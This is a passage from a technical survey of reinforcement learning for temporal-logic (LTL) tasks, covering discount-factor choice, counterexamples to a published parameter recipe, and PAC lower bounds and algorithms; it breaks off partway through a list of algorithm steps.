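Learning a task requires improving the policy as well as evaluating it, but the guarantee covers only evaluation. Xuan and Wang (2024) warn in their conclusion that a new policy can create new rejecting classes, so the condition for uniqueness may fail during policy updates. A state that had a positive value under the old policy can become part of a rejecting class under the new one, and it then keeps its old value.

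*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives a small example. In a state s, the agent can wait, which leaves it in s, or gamble, which leads to the target with probability 1/2 and to a failure state otherwise. The best possible value in s is 1/2. Waiting has the same value as the best action in s, so the Bellman equation accepts any value of 1/2 or more for waiting. Even the correct solution can mislead the agent, because it gives both actions the value 1/2. Waiting once and then gambling is as good as gambling now, but an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting does so at every step and never reaches the target.

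Q-learning can still go wrong here when its estimates start at zero, because its updates use random samples. Suppose the learner gives the newest sample a weight of 1/N, where N counts how often it has tried that action. It gambles first and wins, so its estimate for gambling becomes 1. It then waits once, and the estimate for waiting also becomes 1. Further gambles bring the estimate for gambling down towards 1/2, but the estimate for waiting stays at 1, because each wait updates it towards the larger of the two estimates, which is now the estimate for waiting. The first gamble wins with probability 1/2, so a learner that tries the actions in this order has a 1/2 chance of coming to prefer waiting forever.

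Chang and Bansal (2026) proved in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that undiscounted Q-learning converges to the right values if the environment has no region, apart from terminal states, where the agent can choose to stay forever. The learner knows the terminal states' values and holds them at 1 or 0. Chang and Bansal recover the contraction by measuring each state's error relative to the expected time until the run ends.

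Let w(s) be the longest expected time to the end of a run from state s under any policy. Each action takes one step, so the average of w over the next states is at most w(s) − 1. If the error in every state s is at most d·w(s), then after an update it is at most d(w(s) − 1). Each update therefore multiplies the error relative to w by at most 1 − 1/W, where W is the largest value of w. If W is 1,000 steps, this gives the same contraction as a discount factor of 0.999.

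Hahn and colleagues' random endings turn a Büchi condition into reaching a single state, so the result can apply to LTL tasks as well. But the assumption is hard to meet, because in the alternating task the dot can usually hover between the zones indefinitely, and for FG y the agent can choose never to jump. Chang and Bansal point out that a designer can collapse each region where the agent can stay forever into a single state and get an equivalent problem that meets the assumption. This requires knowing which actions keep the agent inside the region, which a learner without a model does not know in advance.

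Xuan and Wang's 2026 method deals directly with waiting regions in co-safe tasks, which a finite part of a run can complete, such as reaching A and then B. It evaluates each policy twice. The learner uses the first pass, which discounts every step, only to find the states whose value is practically zero, from which the policy cannot reach the target. The second pass holds those states at zero and estimates the other values without discounting. The learner then changes an action only if another is strictly better. This rules out the tie in the waiting example, and Xuan and Wang prove that under this rule no improvement step creates a new dead end. If the estimates are exact, the method stops at an optimal policy after finitely many improvements.

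One test of the method used a small grid with trap cells, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.780. With a discount factor of 0.95, its discounted value is only 0.017, while a quicker policy that succeeds with probability 0.675 has a discounted value of 0.404. The method used this discount factor in its first pass and still reached the best policy after seven improvements, because it checked only whether discounted values were positive.

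In practice the learner has to decide which small values count as zero. The test used a threshold of 0.001. At γ = 0.95, any state 135 or more steps from the target has a value below that, so the method would treat it as hopeless. The guarantee is also weaker when estimates come from a limited number of samples. With high probability, no single change of action would improve the final policy by more than a small amount, but these amounts can add up along a long route.

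### A discount factor just below one

The simplest way to restore a unique solution is to set γ slightly below one, as Bozkurt and colleagues did. In the three-state example, the equation for the dead end becomes V(s₃) = γV(s₃), whose only solution is 0. Waiting also becomes slightly worse than gambling immediately, which breaks the tie.

Discounting amounts to a chance of stopping at each step, as *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) also notes, so when γ is below one, a run cannot stay in any region forever. Chang and Bansal's assumption has a similar effect.

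However, the correction can be extremely slow. With γ = 0.99999, each full update multiplies a stray value in a dead end by 0.99999, so a value of 2 takes about 69,300 updates to fall to 1, or about 693,000 visits to the dead end with a constant learning rate of 0.1. With the learning rate 1/N from the gambling example, halving the value would take about 2^100,000 visits, so the learner converges in theory, but no experiment could run long enough to show it.

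A neural network gains even less from a γ just below one. If it gives a dead end the value 1, the mismatch in the Bellman equation is 0.00001 and its square is 10⁻¹⁰, far below the training loss at which the three networks above levelled off. Starting from low values and holding known dead ends at zero are therefore still worthwhile with such a γ.

A γ below one also brings back the small error from discounting the steps between visits to accepting states. Moving γ closer to one shrinks this error but slows the decay of incorrect value estimates in the same proportion.

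## How close to one the discount factor must be

A learner has to run with fixed values of γ and γ_B, and the limit theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues does not by itself specify which values are close enough to one. They add a corollary that such values exist. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two deterministic memoryless policies that start in the same state. A finite product has finitely many such policies, so d is positive. Each policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability, so there is a γ′ below one such that, for every γ above γ′, every value lies within d/2 of the corresponding satisfaction probability.

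Suppose the best policy has satisfaction probability p. Any worse policy has at most p − d, so its value is below p − d/2, while the value of the best policy is above p − d/2. The policy with the highest value is therefore also the best for the task, and γ′ is a threshold discount factor. (The single-discount reward need not have one, as the frequency example shows.)

A learner cannot use the corollary to compute γ′, because d depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. The gap d can also be tiny, even in an environment with 23 states. Suppose action A enters a loop of accepting states with probability 1/2 and a dead end otherwise. Action B waits one step and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent enters the loop. Otherwise the agent tosses the coin 19 more times and enters the loop only if all of those tosses are heads. B succeeds with probability 1/2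 + 2⁻²⁰, so d is about one in a million.

The value of A is γ/2, and that of B is γ²/2 + 2⁻²⁰γ²¹. B has the higher value only if 1 − γ is below about 0.0000019, so an agent with γ = 0.99999 chooses A. Each extra coin toss adds one state and halves this bound on 1 − γ.

But the agent loses almost nothing by choosing A. Fixing a tolerable loss ε makes more sense than insisting on the best policy. By the same argument, if every policy's value is within ε/2 of its satisfaction probability, the policy with the highest value loses at most ε. The required accuracy no longer depends on d, but a designer still has to know how γ and γ_B affect the errors.

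### How failing runs limit γ_B

Set γ = 1 for the moment, so that waiting costs nothing. Take the slipping policy from earlier, now as a loop through an accepting state that leads to a dead end with probability q after each visit. It always fails, and its value is

V = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B(1 − q)).

For q = 0.001 and γ_B = 0.99, V is 0.91. An agent would prefer this policy to one that satisfies the task with probability 0.9.

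The failing policy ranks below a policy with satisfaction probability p (and value p) only if V < p. Rearranging gives

(1 − γ_B)/γ_B < pq/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.009, so γ_B must be above 0.9911. The bound of Voloshin and colleagues, even without its unnecessary factor of 2, would require 0.9991. The table gives the smallest sufficient γ_B for other cases.

| Satisfaction probability of the alternative | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 |
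|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.9911 | 0.99910 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9990 | 0.99990 |
| 0.1 | 0.9989 | 0.99989 | 0.999989 |

As q shrinks, the required γ_B approaches one, so no γ_B below one is safe in every environment, even under the most favourable assumption about waiting. The table also shows that hard tasks need a larger γ_B. If the best available policy succeeds only one time in ten, γ_B has to be about 80 times closer to one than if it succeeds nine times in ten.

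### How waiting limits γ

Now let γ be below one again. A loop that always succeeds, with n waiting steps between accepting visits, has the value (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ) found earlier. For the agent to prefer it to a gamble with success probability p, we need

1 − γⁿ < ((1 − p)/p) · (1 − γ_B)/γ_B.

With γ_B = 0.99, p = 0.9 and n = 999, γ must be above about 0.9999989, which gives an effective horizon of almost 900,000 steps.

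The factor (1 − γ_B)/γ_B appears in both conditions, and they pull in opposite directions. Failing runs require it to be small, while long waits require it to be large compared with 1 − γⁿ. Suppose an agent may face either of two choices. In one, it can take the failing loop or a gamble that succeeds with a small probability δ. In the other, it can take the loop that always succeeds or a gamble that succeeds with probability 1 − δ. Choosing wrongly costs δ in both cases. Putting the two conditions together, the agent is right in both only if

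1 − γⁿ < δ²q/(1 − δ)².

With q = 0.001, n = 999 and δ = 0.1, the effective horizon must exceed about 81 million steps. In general, the required horizon grows in proportion to the length of the waits and to 1/q, the average number of accepting visits in a failing run. It also grows with the inverse square of the loss that the designer wants to exclude, so ruling out losses of 1% takes about 100 times the horizon needed for losses of 10%.

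### An explicit recipe

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticise earlier work for proving only that suitable parameters exist, or for giving unnecessarily strict bounds. They provide formulas instead. Their scheme, mentioned earlier in connection with Shao's thesis, counts accepting visits. When the counter is n, an accepting visit earns a reward Rₙ of at most U and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − Rₙ. Every other step multiplies them by γ. If all the rewards equal U, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

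The formulas use three averages:

- C is the number of accepting visits that a run makes before it enters a rejecting recurrent class.
- C′ is the number of non-accepting states that a run passes through before it enters an accepting class.
- N is the number of steps between accepting visits inside an accepting class.

For a policy with satisfaction probability p, Shao and Kwiatkowska derive a lower and an upper bound on the value:

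p · γ^(C′ + N/U) ≤ value ≤ p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − U)^C).

The upper bound is that of Bozkurt and colleagues with 1 − U for γ_B and a count of accepting visits instead of all steps. In the lower bound, N/U stands for the waiting during the roughly 1/U visits over which a successful run collects its reward. Shao and Kwiatkowska then recommend

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + C′),

and add that upper bounds on C, C′ and N will do if the exact averages are unavailable.

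They illustrate this with a grid of four rows and ten columns, in which the agent must eventually stay on cells labelled a and never touch a cell labelled c. The agent starts at the left end of the second row. If it goes up, it enters the top row, where it can only move right through nine cells labelled a and into an unlabelled cell that it can never leave. If it goes down, it reaches a gate that sends it right with probability 0.8 and otherwise onto a cell labelled c. After the gate, eight more steps lead to a cell labelled a where it can stay forever. Going down therefore satisfies the task with probability 0.8, and going up never does.

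Shao and Kwiatkowska take C and C′ to be about 10 and N to be 1. Their formulas then give U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, which they call sufficient to guarantee optimality.

### Testing the recipe

The appendix of Shao and Kwiatkowska includes code for a model of this grid, so anyone can check the claim by hand. An agent that goes up and jumps in the first labelled cell makes one waiting step and ten accepting visits. With a constant reward of 0.1, its value is 0.95 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 0.62. An agent that goes down makes ten waiting steps before its first accepting visit, and its value is 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.48. Going up has the higher value, so the agent goes up and fails every time. The ranking becomes correct only when γ is above about 0.977.

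Let M = C·N + C′. With the recommended parameters, the lower bound is p(1 − 1/M)^M, which is at most p/e ≈ 0.37p. The upper bound for a policy that always fails is 1 − (1 − 1/C)^C, which is at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. The bounds therefore overlap even if one policy always succeeds and the other always fails, so they cannot justify the recommended parameters.

Shao and Kwiatkowska state at the end of the proof, but not in the main text, that the parameters "generally" suffice if the satisfaction probabilities of the best and next-best policies differ by about 0.5. In the grid the difference is 0.8, and the constant reward still selects the wrong policy.

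The recipe can also fail when the policies' satisfaction probabilities differ by 1, the largest possible gap. Suppose one policy waits 100 steps and then always enters a loop of accepting states, while another visits accepting states ten times and then always fails. Here C = 10, C′ = 100 and N = 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 1 − 1/110. The successful policy has value 0.40 and the failing one 0.65.

In the failing loop with q = 0.001, C is 1,000 and the recipe gives U = 0.001. The loop then has a value of 0.50, which is higher than that of a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.4. This example is closer to the case the proof's condition excludes, because the gap is only 0.4.

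In the theorem behind the recipe, Shao and Kwiatkowska claim that there are a U and a γ, each at most 1, for which every choice of rewards between 0 and U makes the value-maximising policy optimal. This is too strong if γ is below 1. Suppose U = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and every reward is 0.001, which the claim allows. A loop that always succeeds and is accepting at every second step then has value 0.09, and the agent prefers a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.5. The exponent in the lower bound should divide N by the reward the run actually earns, not by U. The claim is correct if γ = 1, because waiting is not discounted, but then the Bellman equation can have several solutions.

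The last step of the proof also assumes that the best policy's value is at least its satisfaction probability. This can fail when γ is below one. In the grid, going down has a value of 0.72 at γ = 0.99 but a satisfaction probability of 0.8. The argument from Bozkurt and colleagues' corollary, in which each error stays below half the gap, easily fixes this.

### Putting the gap into the formulas

The repaired argument gives a recipe of its own. Let δ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. The excess of a failing policy is at most U·C, and the value that a successful policy loses to waiting is at most (1 − γ)(C′ + N/U), provided that every accepting visit earns U. It is enough for each of these to be at most δ/2, so a designer can take

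U = δ/(2C) and γ = 1 − δ²/(4CN + 2δC′).

This calculation uses only the paper's bounds but does not appear in the paper. The table compares the two recipes, with a constant reward throughout.

| Example | Gap δ | Original U, γ | Best policy | Failing policy | U, γ with the gap | Best policy | Failing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with the gate | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.04, 0.9886 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
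| 100 waiting steps against ten visits | 1 | 0.1, 0.9909 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.05, 0.9958 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Gamble of 0.4 against the failing loop | 0.4 | 0.001, 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.0002, 0.99996 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A designer who doesn't know δ can use any tolerable loss ε instead, and the chosen policy then loses at most ε. The effective horizon is 4CN/ε² + 2C′/ε. Its main term has the same form as the necessary condition derived above, with 1/q in place of C and n in place of N, so a better proof could lower it by at most a constant factor. For C = 1,000, N = 10 and ε = 1%, the main term is 400 million steps.

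One can also use the formulas to find what a given pair of factors guarantees. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in both of their grid studies without deriving the values from the environments. Here U is 0.01. If the tolerable loss is 0.1, the guarantee covers environments where failing runs make at most 5 accepting visits on average and successful loops have up to about 50 waiting steps between visits, provided the delay before the loops is short. Outside those limits the policy may still be correct, but the bounds no longer guarantee it.

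### Estimating the counts from the size of the environment

C, C′ and N describe how runs behave under policies that the learner hasn't found yet. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest estimating them from the number of states |S| and the smallest nonzero transition probability p_min, which they say are commonly assumed to be known. They state that C and C′ are at most |S|/p_min, and that N is at most |S|.

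In one example, an agent climbs a ladder with ten rungs, numbered 0 to 9, and rung 0 is accepting. On each rung the agent moves up with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls back to rung 0. Moving up from rung 9 leads to a dead end. There are 11 states and p_min is 1/2, so the stated bound on C is 22. But each attempt from rung 0 has only a 1/1,024 probability of making the ten successful moves in a row that lead to the dead end, so the run visits rung 0 an average of 1,024 times before it fails.

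Putting the stated bounds into the original formulas, with C = C′ = 22 and N = 11, gives U = 1/22 and γ = 1 − 1/264. The policy on the ladder then has value 0.91, although it always fails. Adding a start state and a gamble that leads to an accepting loop with probability 1/2 raises the number of states to 13. With the parameters recomputed, the ladder still has a value above 0.9, so the agent would choose it over the gamble even though the ladder always fails.

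The same ladder also violates the other two bounds. If rung 0 is not accepting and the top leads to an accepting loop, a run takes 2,046 steps on average to reach the loop, but the stated limit for C′ is 22. This policy always succeeds, yet its value is 0.11 when γ = 1 − 1/264. If the top is instead an accepting state from which the agent returns to rung 0, accepting visits are about 2,050 steps apart on average, but the limit for N is 11.

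The bound |S|/p_min does hold if a run can only stay in its current state or move to one it has not visited, because it then spends at most 1/p_min steps on average in each state. For general environments, the earlier proof that a run enters a recurrent class with probability 1 gives a bound of |S|/p_min^|S| steps on average, which is 22,528 for the ladder. This bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and so can the true average, since each extra rung of the ladder doubles it.

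Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, adds an assumption to the theorem, numbered 6.8, that the environment has finitely many states and actions. Shao needs it because a run in a continuous space might not reach a recurrent class in finitely many steps. The examples above are all finite, so they satisfy it. The thesis repeats the formulas for U and γ and the bound |S|/p_min, and its appendix keeps the condition about a gap of 0.5.

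### Measured satisfaction probabilities

The experiments do not depend on these formulas. Shao and Kwiatkowska set U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in all three environments. They repeated each experiment 100 times, and every 10,000 training steps they used the model checker PRISM to compute the current policy's satisfaction probability. This probability measures performance on the task directly, whereas collected reward can rise while the policy gets worse, as the ranking errors above show.

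Their reward rises in equal steps with the counter, from 0 to U, and stays at U once the counter reaches a limit K. In the grid with the gate, with K = 10 and γ = 0.99, replacing a constant reward with this one lowers the value of going up from 0.64 to 0.30, but lowers the value of going down only from 0.72 to 0.71. However, a successful run takes longer to collect its reward, needing about 15 accepting visits on average instead of the 10 needed with a constant reward of 0.1.

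They changed the parameters one at a time in this grid to test how much each one matters. The next table compares what they reported with the values that follow from their definitions.

| U | γ | Going down, constant reward | Going up, constant reward | Going down, rising reward | Going up, rising reward | Reported result with the rising reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.30 | Finds the best policy |
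| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.85 | Fails |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.23 | Fails |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.03 | Finds the best policy |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.31 | Finds the best policy |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.27 | Not reported |

The calculation agrees with every reported result. At U = 0.5 going up has the higher value, and at γ = 0.9 the two policies have almost the same value, so a learner has little signal for choosing between them. The recommended parameters, in the last row, rank the policies correctly with the rising reward used in the experiments but not with the constant reward, which the theorem also covers.

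Shao and Kwiatkowska conclude from the two successful changes that looser parameters do no harm, so limited knowledge of the environment is enough. But once the counter has reached its limit, U = 0.01 with γ = 0.99 discounts accepting and non-accepting steps by the same factor, 0.99. This is the single-discount reward, so in the frequency example the agent would again take the gamble at α = 0.6. The grid is too easy a test to expose this problem, because its only successful run ends in a cell where every step is accepting.

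Their other two environments do have waits between visits. One is an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction or slips to either side, each with probability 1/3. It must visit one of two camps infinitely often and never fall into a hole. The other is an office with icy patches, where the agent must never hit an obstacle and must either patrol between two places in a corridor, or write a letter and then go back and forth between the tea and its desk. For the office they lowered K to 5, because long distances make accepting visits rare within an episode of 1,000 steps.

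Shao and Kwiatkowska compared three versions of their algorithm with methods by Bozkurt and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues, and Hasanbeig and colleagues. One version uses the rising reward. Another keeps the reward constant but uses each real step to update the estimates for every automaton state, much like the counterfactual replay described earlier. The third combines the two. On the frozen lake, the two versions with counterfactual updates reached the best policy after about 150,000 training steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. The combined version was also the fastest in the grid and in the office. In the office, it took 236 seconds to run six million training steps, while the version with only the rising reward took 171. However, the combined version found the best policy after 27.5 seconds, and the rising-reward version found it after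 96.8.

The method of Bozkurt and colleagues was run with γ_B = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, much lower than the original 0.99 and 0.99999. In the grid with the gate, the values of the right and wrong choices then differ by only 0.08, whereas the original parameters would give values of 0.80 and 0.10. Part of the slow convergence may therefore come from the parameters, although the original ones also give smaller rewards, which could slow learning in other ways.

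The method of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge in the grid. Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute this to its lack of a guarantee, but the cause is more likely to be in the learning. If the method rewards every accepting visit equally, as it should when there is only one accepting set, then with γ = 0.99 going down scores 0.72 and going up scores about 0.09, so the reward ranks the two policies correctly.

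The algorithm departs from the theorem by ignoring the counter. To save memory, it stores a single estimate for each pair of environment state and automaton state. Shao and Kwiatkowska argue that this estimate converges to the value at counter zero. In general it can't, because the learner updates the same entry with small rewards early in a run and larger ones later, so the entry settles at some average. This is probably harmless for failing runs, since an average of rewards between 0 and U is also between 0 and U, which is all the upper bound on the value requires. The experiments are consistent with that but don't test it separately.

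## Choosing a discount factor in an unknown environment

The formulas for γ_B and γ depend on how long successful runs wait and how many accepting visits failing runs make. A learner in an unknown environment cannot reliably set the discount factors by estimating these numbers from experience, because two environments that require different discount factors can produce almost identical data, however long the learner observes them.

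Suppose a robot can push a stuck door, which opens with probability p at each push and leads to a loop of accepting states. It can also take a side route, which leads to the same loop with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead end. If p is positive, however small, the robot should keep pushing, because it will eventually succeed with probability 1. If p is 0, it should take the side route.

Pushing has the value γp/(1 − γ + γp), and the side route has the value γ/2. Pushing has the higher value only if

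1 − γ < p/(1 − p),

so the threshold discount factor is about 1 − p. If p is one in a million, pushing has a value of only 0.09 at γ = 0.99999, and the robot takes the side route.

Now suppose the robot has pushed 10,000 times and the door has not moved. This is certain if p is 0 and has probability 0.99 if p is one in a million, so the robot can't tell the two cases apart. With more pushes it could, but the same problem would remain for a smaller p. Setting γ to exactly one would make the values rank the two actions correctly for every p, but the robot still would not know whether p is positive.

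### What no learner can guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects almost all LTL tasks and every learning algorithm, with or without discounting. They use the probably approximately correct (PAC) standard, in which a designer picks a tolerable loss ε and failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

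The argument uses two environments with three states each. The agent starts in g, and the task is to reach h, written F h. In one environment, action a₁ leads to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads to q, a dead end, with probability p. Both actions otherwise leave the agent in g. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. In each environment, always choosing the action that can lead to h succeeds with probability 1, and always choosing the other action never succeeds.

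Until the agent has left g at least once, the data from the two environments look exactly alike. No policy is good in both, because if a policy reaches h with probability x in one, it reaches h with probability 1 − x in the other. Without having seen an exit, a learner therefore has a chance of at most 1/2 of finding a good policy in at least one of the environments. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. The probability of failure is then at least (1 − p)^N/2, and keeping it below δ requires

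N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p shrinks, even when ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions are fixed. So no sample size that depends only on those four quantities, polynomial or not, is always large enough. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

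Yang and colleagues extend the result from F h to every formula that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of a run always determine whether it satisfies the formula, as with "a holds now and at the next step". For any other formula, there is a run where this can still change after any number of steps, as with FG y while the dot stays in yellow. If g and h are yellow and q is not, the two environments pose the same problem for FG y as for F h. PAC algorithms exist for finitary formulas.

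Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the first pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of runs rose steadily as p fell. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential, but they lowered p by a constant factor each time, so growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential.

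In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a similar result for reaching and safety tasks. Their learner outputs a new policy at every step forever, and they count the policies that are worse than ε-optimal. No algorithm can guarantee a bound on this count that depends only on ε, δ and the sizes of the environment and the formula. Yang and colleagues, who instead count samples until the first good policy, regard this theorem as a weaker version of their own. Their theorem covers all non-finitary formulas and learners that can sample anywhere.

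A second theorem of Alur, Bansal and colleagues shows that no choice of rewards and single discount factor, made without knowing the transition probabilities, selects the right policy in every environment, even for the task of reaching a goal. In their example, one action leads straight to the goal with probability p₁. The other leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability p₂ at each step. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, the rewards must favour the direct action by some margin m. Because of discounting, rewards after some step t are too small to close even half of this margin. The rewards therefore still favour the direct action if p₁ is slightly below 1 and p₂ is positive but so small that the agent is almost always still waiting at step t. In that case, however, waiting reaches the goal with certainty and the direct action does not.

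The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. Its argument relies only on late rewards being negligible, so it also applies to two discount factors if both are below one. The loss in this example can be tiny because p₁ may be close to 1, but in the door example it is one half.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the surrogate objectives are PAC-learnable for any fixed setting of their parameters, as ordinary discounted return is. If so, a learner can find a near-optimal policy for given γ and γ_B from a predictable amount of data. However, it cannot learn from the data how far that policy's value is from its satisfaction probability.

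### Assuming something about the environment

In the door example, a lower bound on p would be enough. If the robot knew that p is either 0 or at least 0.001, then 4,603 failed pushes would leave a chance of less than 1% that the door can open. The robot could also set γ to 0.9991, since the threshold is then about 0.999. Several algorithms make assumptions of this kind, but they require the designer to know different things.

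Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi assume a time scale, the ε-recurrence time, in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*. For a policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some recurrent class twice. For an environment, it is the largest T of any deterministic memoryless policy. If the robot knows that T is 1,000 for ε = 0.05, then either the door opens within 1,000 pushes with probability at least 0.95, or it never opens.

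Their algorithm builds a model of the product from counts. It treats a state-action pair as known after k samples, and until then it assumes the action leads to an accepting state that the agent never leaves. This makes unexplored actions attractive. The algorithm computes the best policy in the model, runs it for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. It stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

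The proof requires each transition probability to be accurate to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of states. An error of this size changes the probability of reaching any given state within T steps by at most ε. After T steps, the recurrent class can be identified in nearly every run. The satisfaction probability of each policy in the model is therefore within 3ε of the true one. This error can count twice when choosing the best policy in the model, so the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, k grows like |S|²T²/ε². The number of steps the algorithm takes with a policy that is not 9ε-optimal grows like |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |A| is the number of actions.

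In one test, an agent on a small grid had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, and Perez and colleagues chose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, their formula requires k, the number of samples of each action in each state, to be about 71 million to guarantee a loss of at most 0.3. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it return was optimal. They conclude that k may be needlessly large in practice.

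A designer who doesn't know T can bound it using p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

On the grid, where p_min is 0.2, this gives a T of about 22 billion instead of 19. Since k grows with T², the algorithm would need about 10¹⁸ times as many samples. The general bound of |S|/p_min^|S| steps gives an effective horizon of more than 10²¹ steps on this grid when used in the earlier formulas for the discount factor, even for a tolerable loss of 0.1.

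*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes a known p_min but bounds regret instead. The learner runs one policy per episode, and its regret after K episodes is the sum, over those episodes, of the best satisfaction probability minus the probability under the policy used. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. The learner can stop once the bound on this average is small enough.

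The algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, and p_min lets it do so in finite time. From the resulting graph, it determines which regions of the product satisfy the task, then learns to reach them while avoiding the rest. In each episode, it considers all transition probabilities consistent with the data and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable ones. An episode ends at the goal or at a deadline, which the algorithm recomputes for each episode. Without a deadline, an episode could last forever if its policy never reached the goal.

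The constants are large here as well. For a product with four states and two actions, δ = 0.1 and deadlines of at most ten steps, the first term of their bound alone requires about 420 million episodes to bring the average regret below 0.1. A small average regret also allows occasional bad policies. A learner that failed completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have a regret of about √K after K episodes, although it would never stop failing.

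The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues can also misclassify regions. It uses a Rabin automaton and counts a region as satisfying only if it contains no state from any of the sets that a run may visit only finitely often. For FG y, the automaton has one state for when the dot is in yellow and another for when it is not, and a run may visit the second only finitely often. If the dot can move in and out of yellow freely, both states belong to the same region, so the algorithm would classify the region as failing even though the dot could stay in yellow. The standard remedy is to remove, for each Rabin pair, the states that a run may visit only finitely often, and to search the rest for regions where the agent can stay forever. Majumdar and colleagues tested only tasks of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, where this problem doesn't arise. On these tasks, their method converged in fewer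 episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

A third quantity is the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the goal among the runs that reach it. In 2024, Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee proposed PAC learning for reaching tasks under a bound on this distance. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to games in which an opponent tries to keep the agent from the goal. This approach requires knowing less about bad policies, because the bound has to hold for only one optimal policy, whereas the recurrence time covers every deterministic memoryless policy.

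If the distance is at most L, successful runs take at most L steps on average, so at most a fraction L/H of them can take longer than H steps. The 2026 paper cuts off runs after H = 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which lowers the probability of reaching the goal by at most ε/2. An algorithm for tasks with a fixed time limit then only has to find a policy within ε/2 of the best. For L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the time limit is 2,020 steps.

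For reaching tasks, L can also be used to choose a discount factor. If reaching the goal at step T is worth γ^T, no policy's value exceeds its probability of reaching the goal. By the earlier bound on the loss from delay, an optimal policy with probability p* and distance L has a value of at least p*γ^L. The highest-value policy therefore has at least this value, and choosing γ = 1 − ε/L ensures that it reaches the goal with probability at least p* − ε. With L = 100 and ε = 0.1, γ = 0.999 is enough. In the door example L is about 1/p, so a designer who can supply L already has the information that the data could not provide.

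### Letting the discount approach one during learning

A learner without such knowledge can raise γ in stages, for example by using γ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ in stage k, which doubles the effective horizon each time. If a push opens the door with probability one in a million, pushing has the higher value from stage 20 on. By then, the robot must also have pushed often enough to see the door open, or its estimate of p will still be 0.

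In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) credit Le and co-authors (2024) with the first guarantee of this kind for all LTL tasks. Le and co-authors turn the task into one of maximising average reward, covered in the next section, and solve a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching one. In the limit, the satisfaction probability of the learned policies converges to the best possible. Palasamudram and colleagues object that discount factors have no direct connection to the structure of the environment, so the analysis does not show when the policies become optimal. They also note that Le and co-authors did not implement the method.

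Their own algorithm uses no discount factor. It applies the same idea to the quantities that PAC algorithms need, by guessing them and improving the guesses. In stage k it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ, and it aims for a loss of at most 2⁻ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Each stage has four steps:

1. Simulate the environment a prescribed number of times and add the observed transitions to a model.
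2. Collapse each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state, as Chang and Bansal suggested for undiscounted Q-learning.
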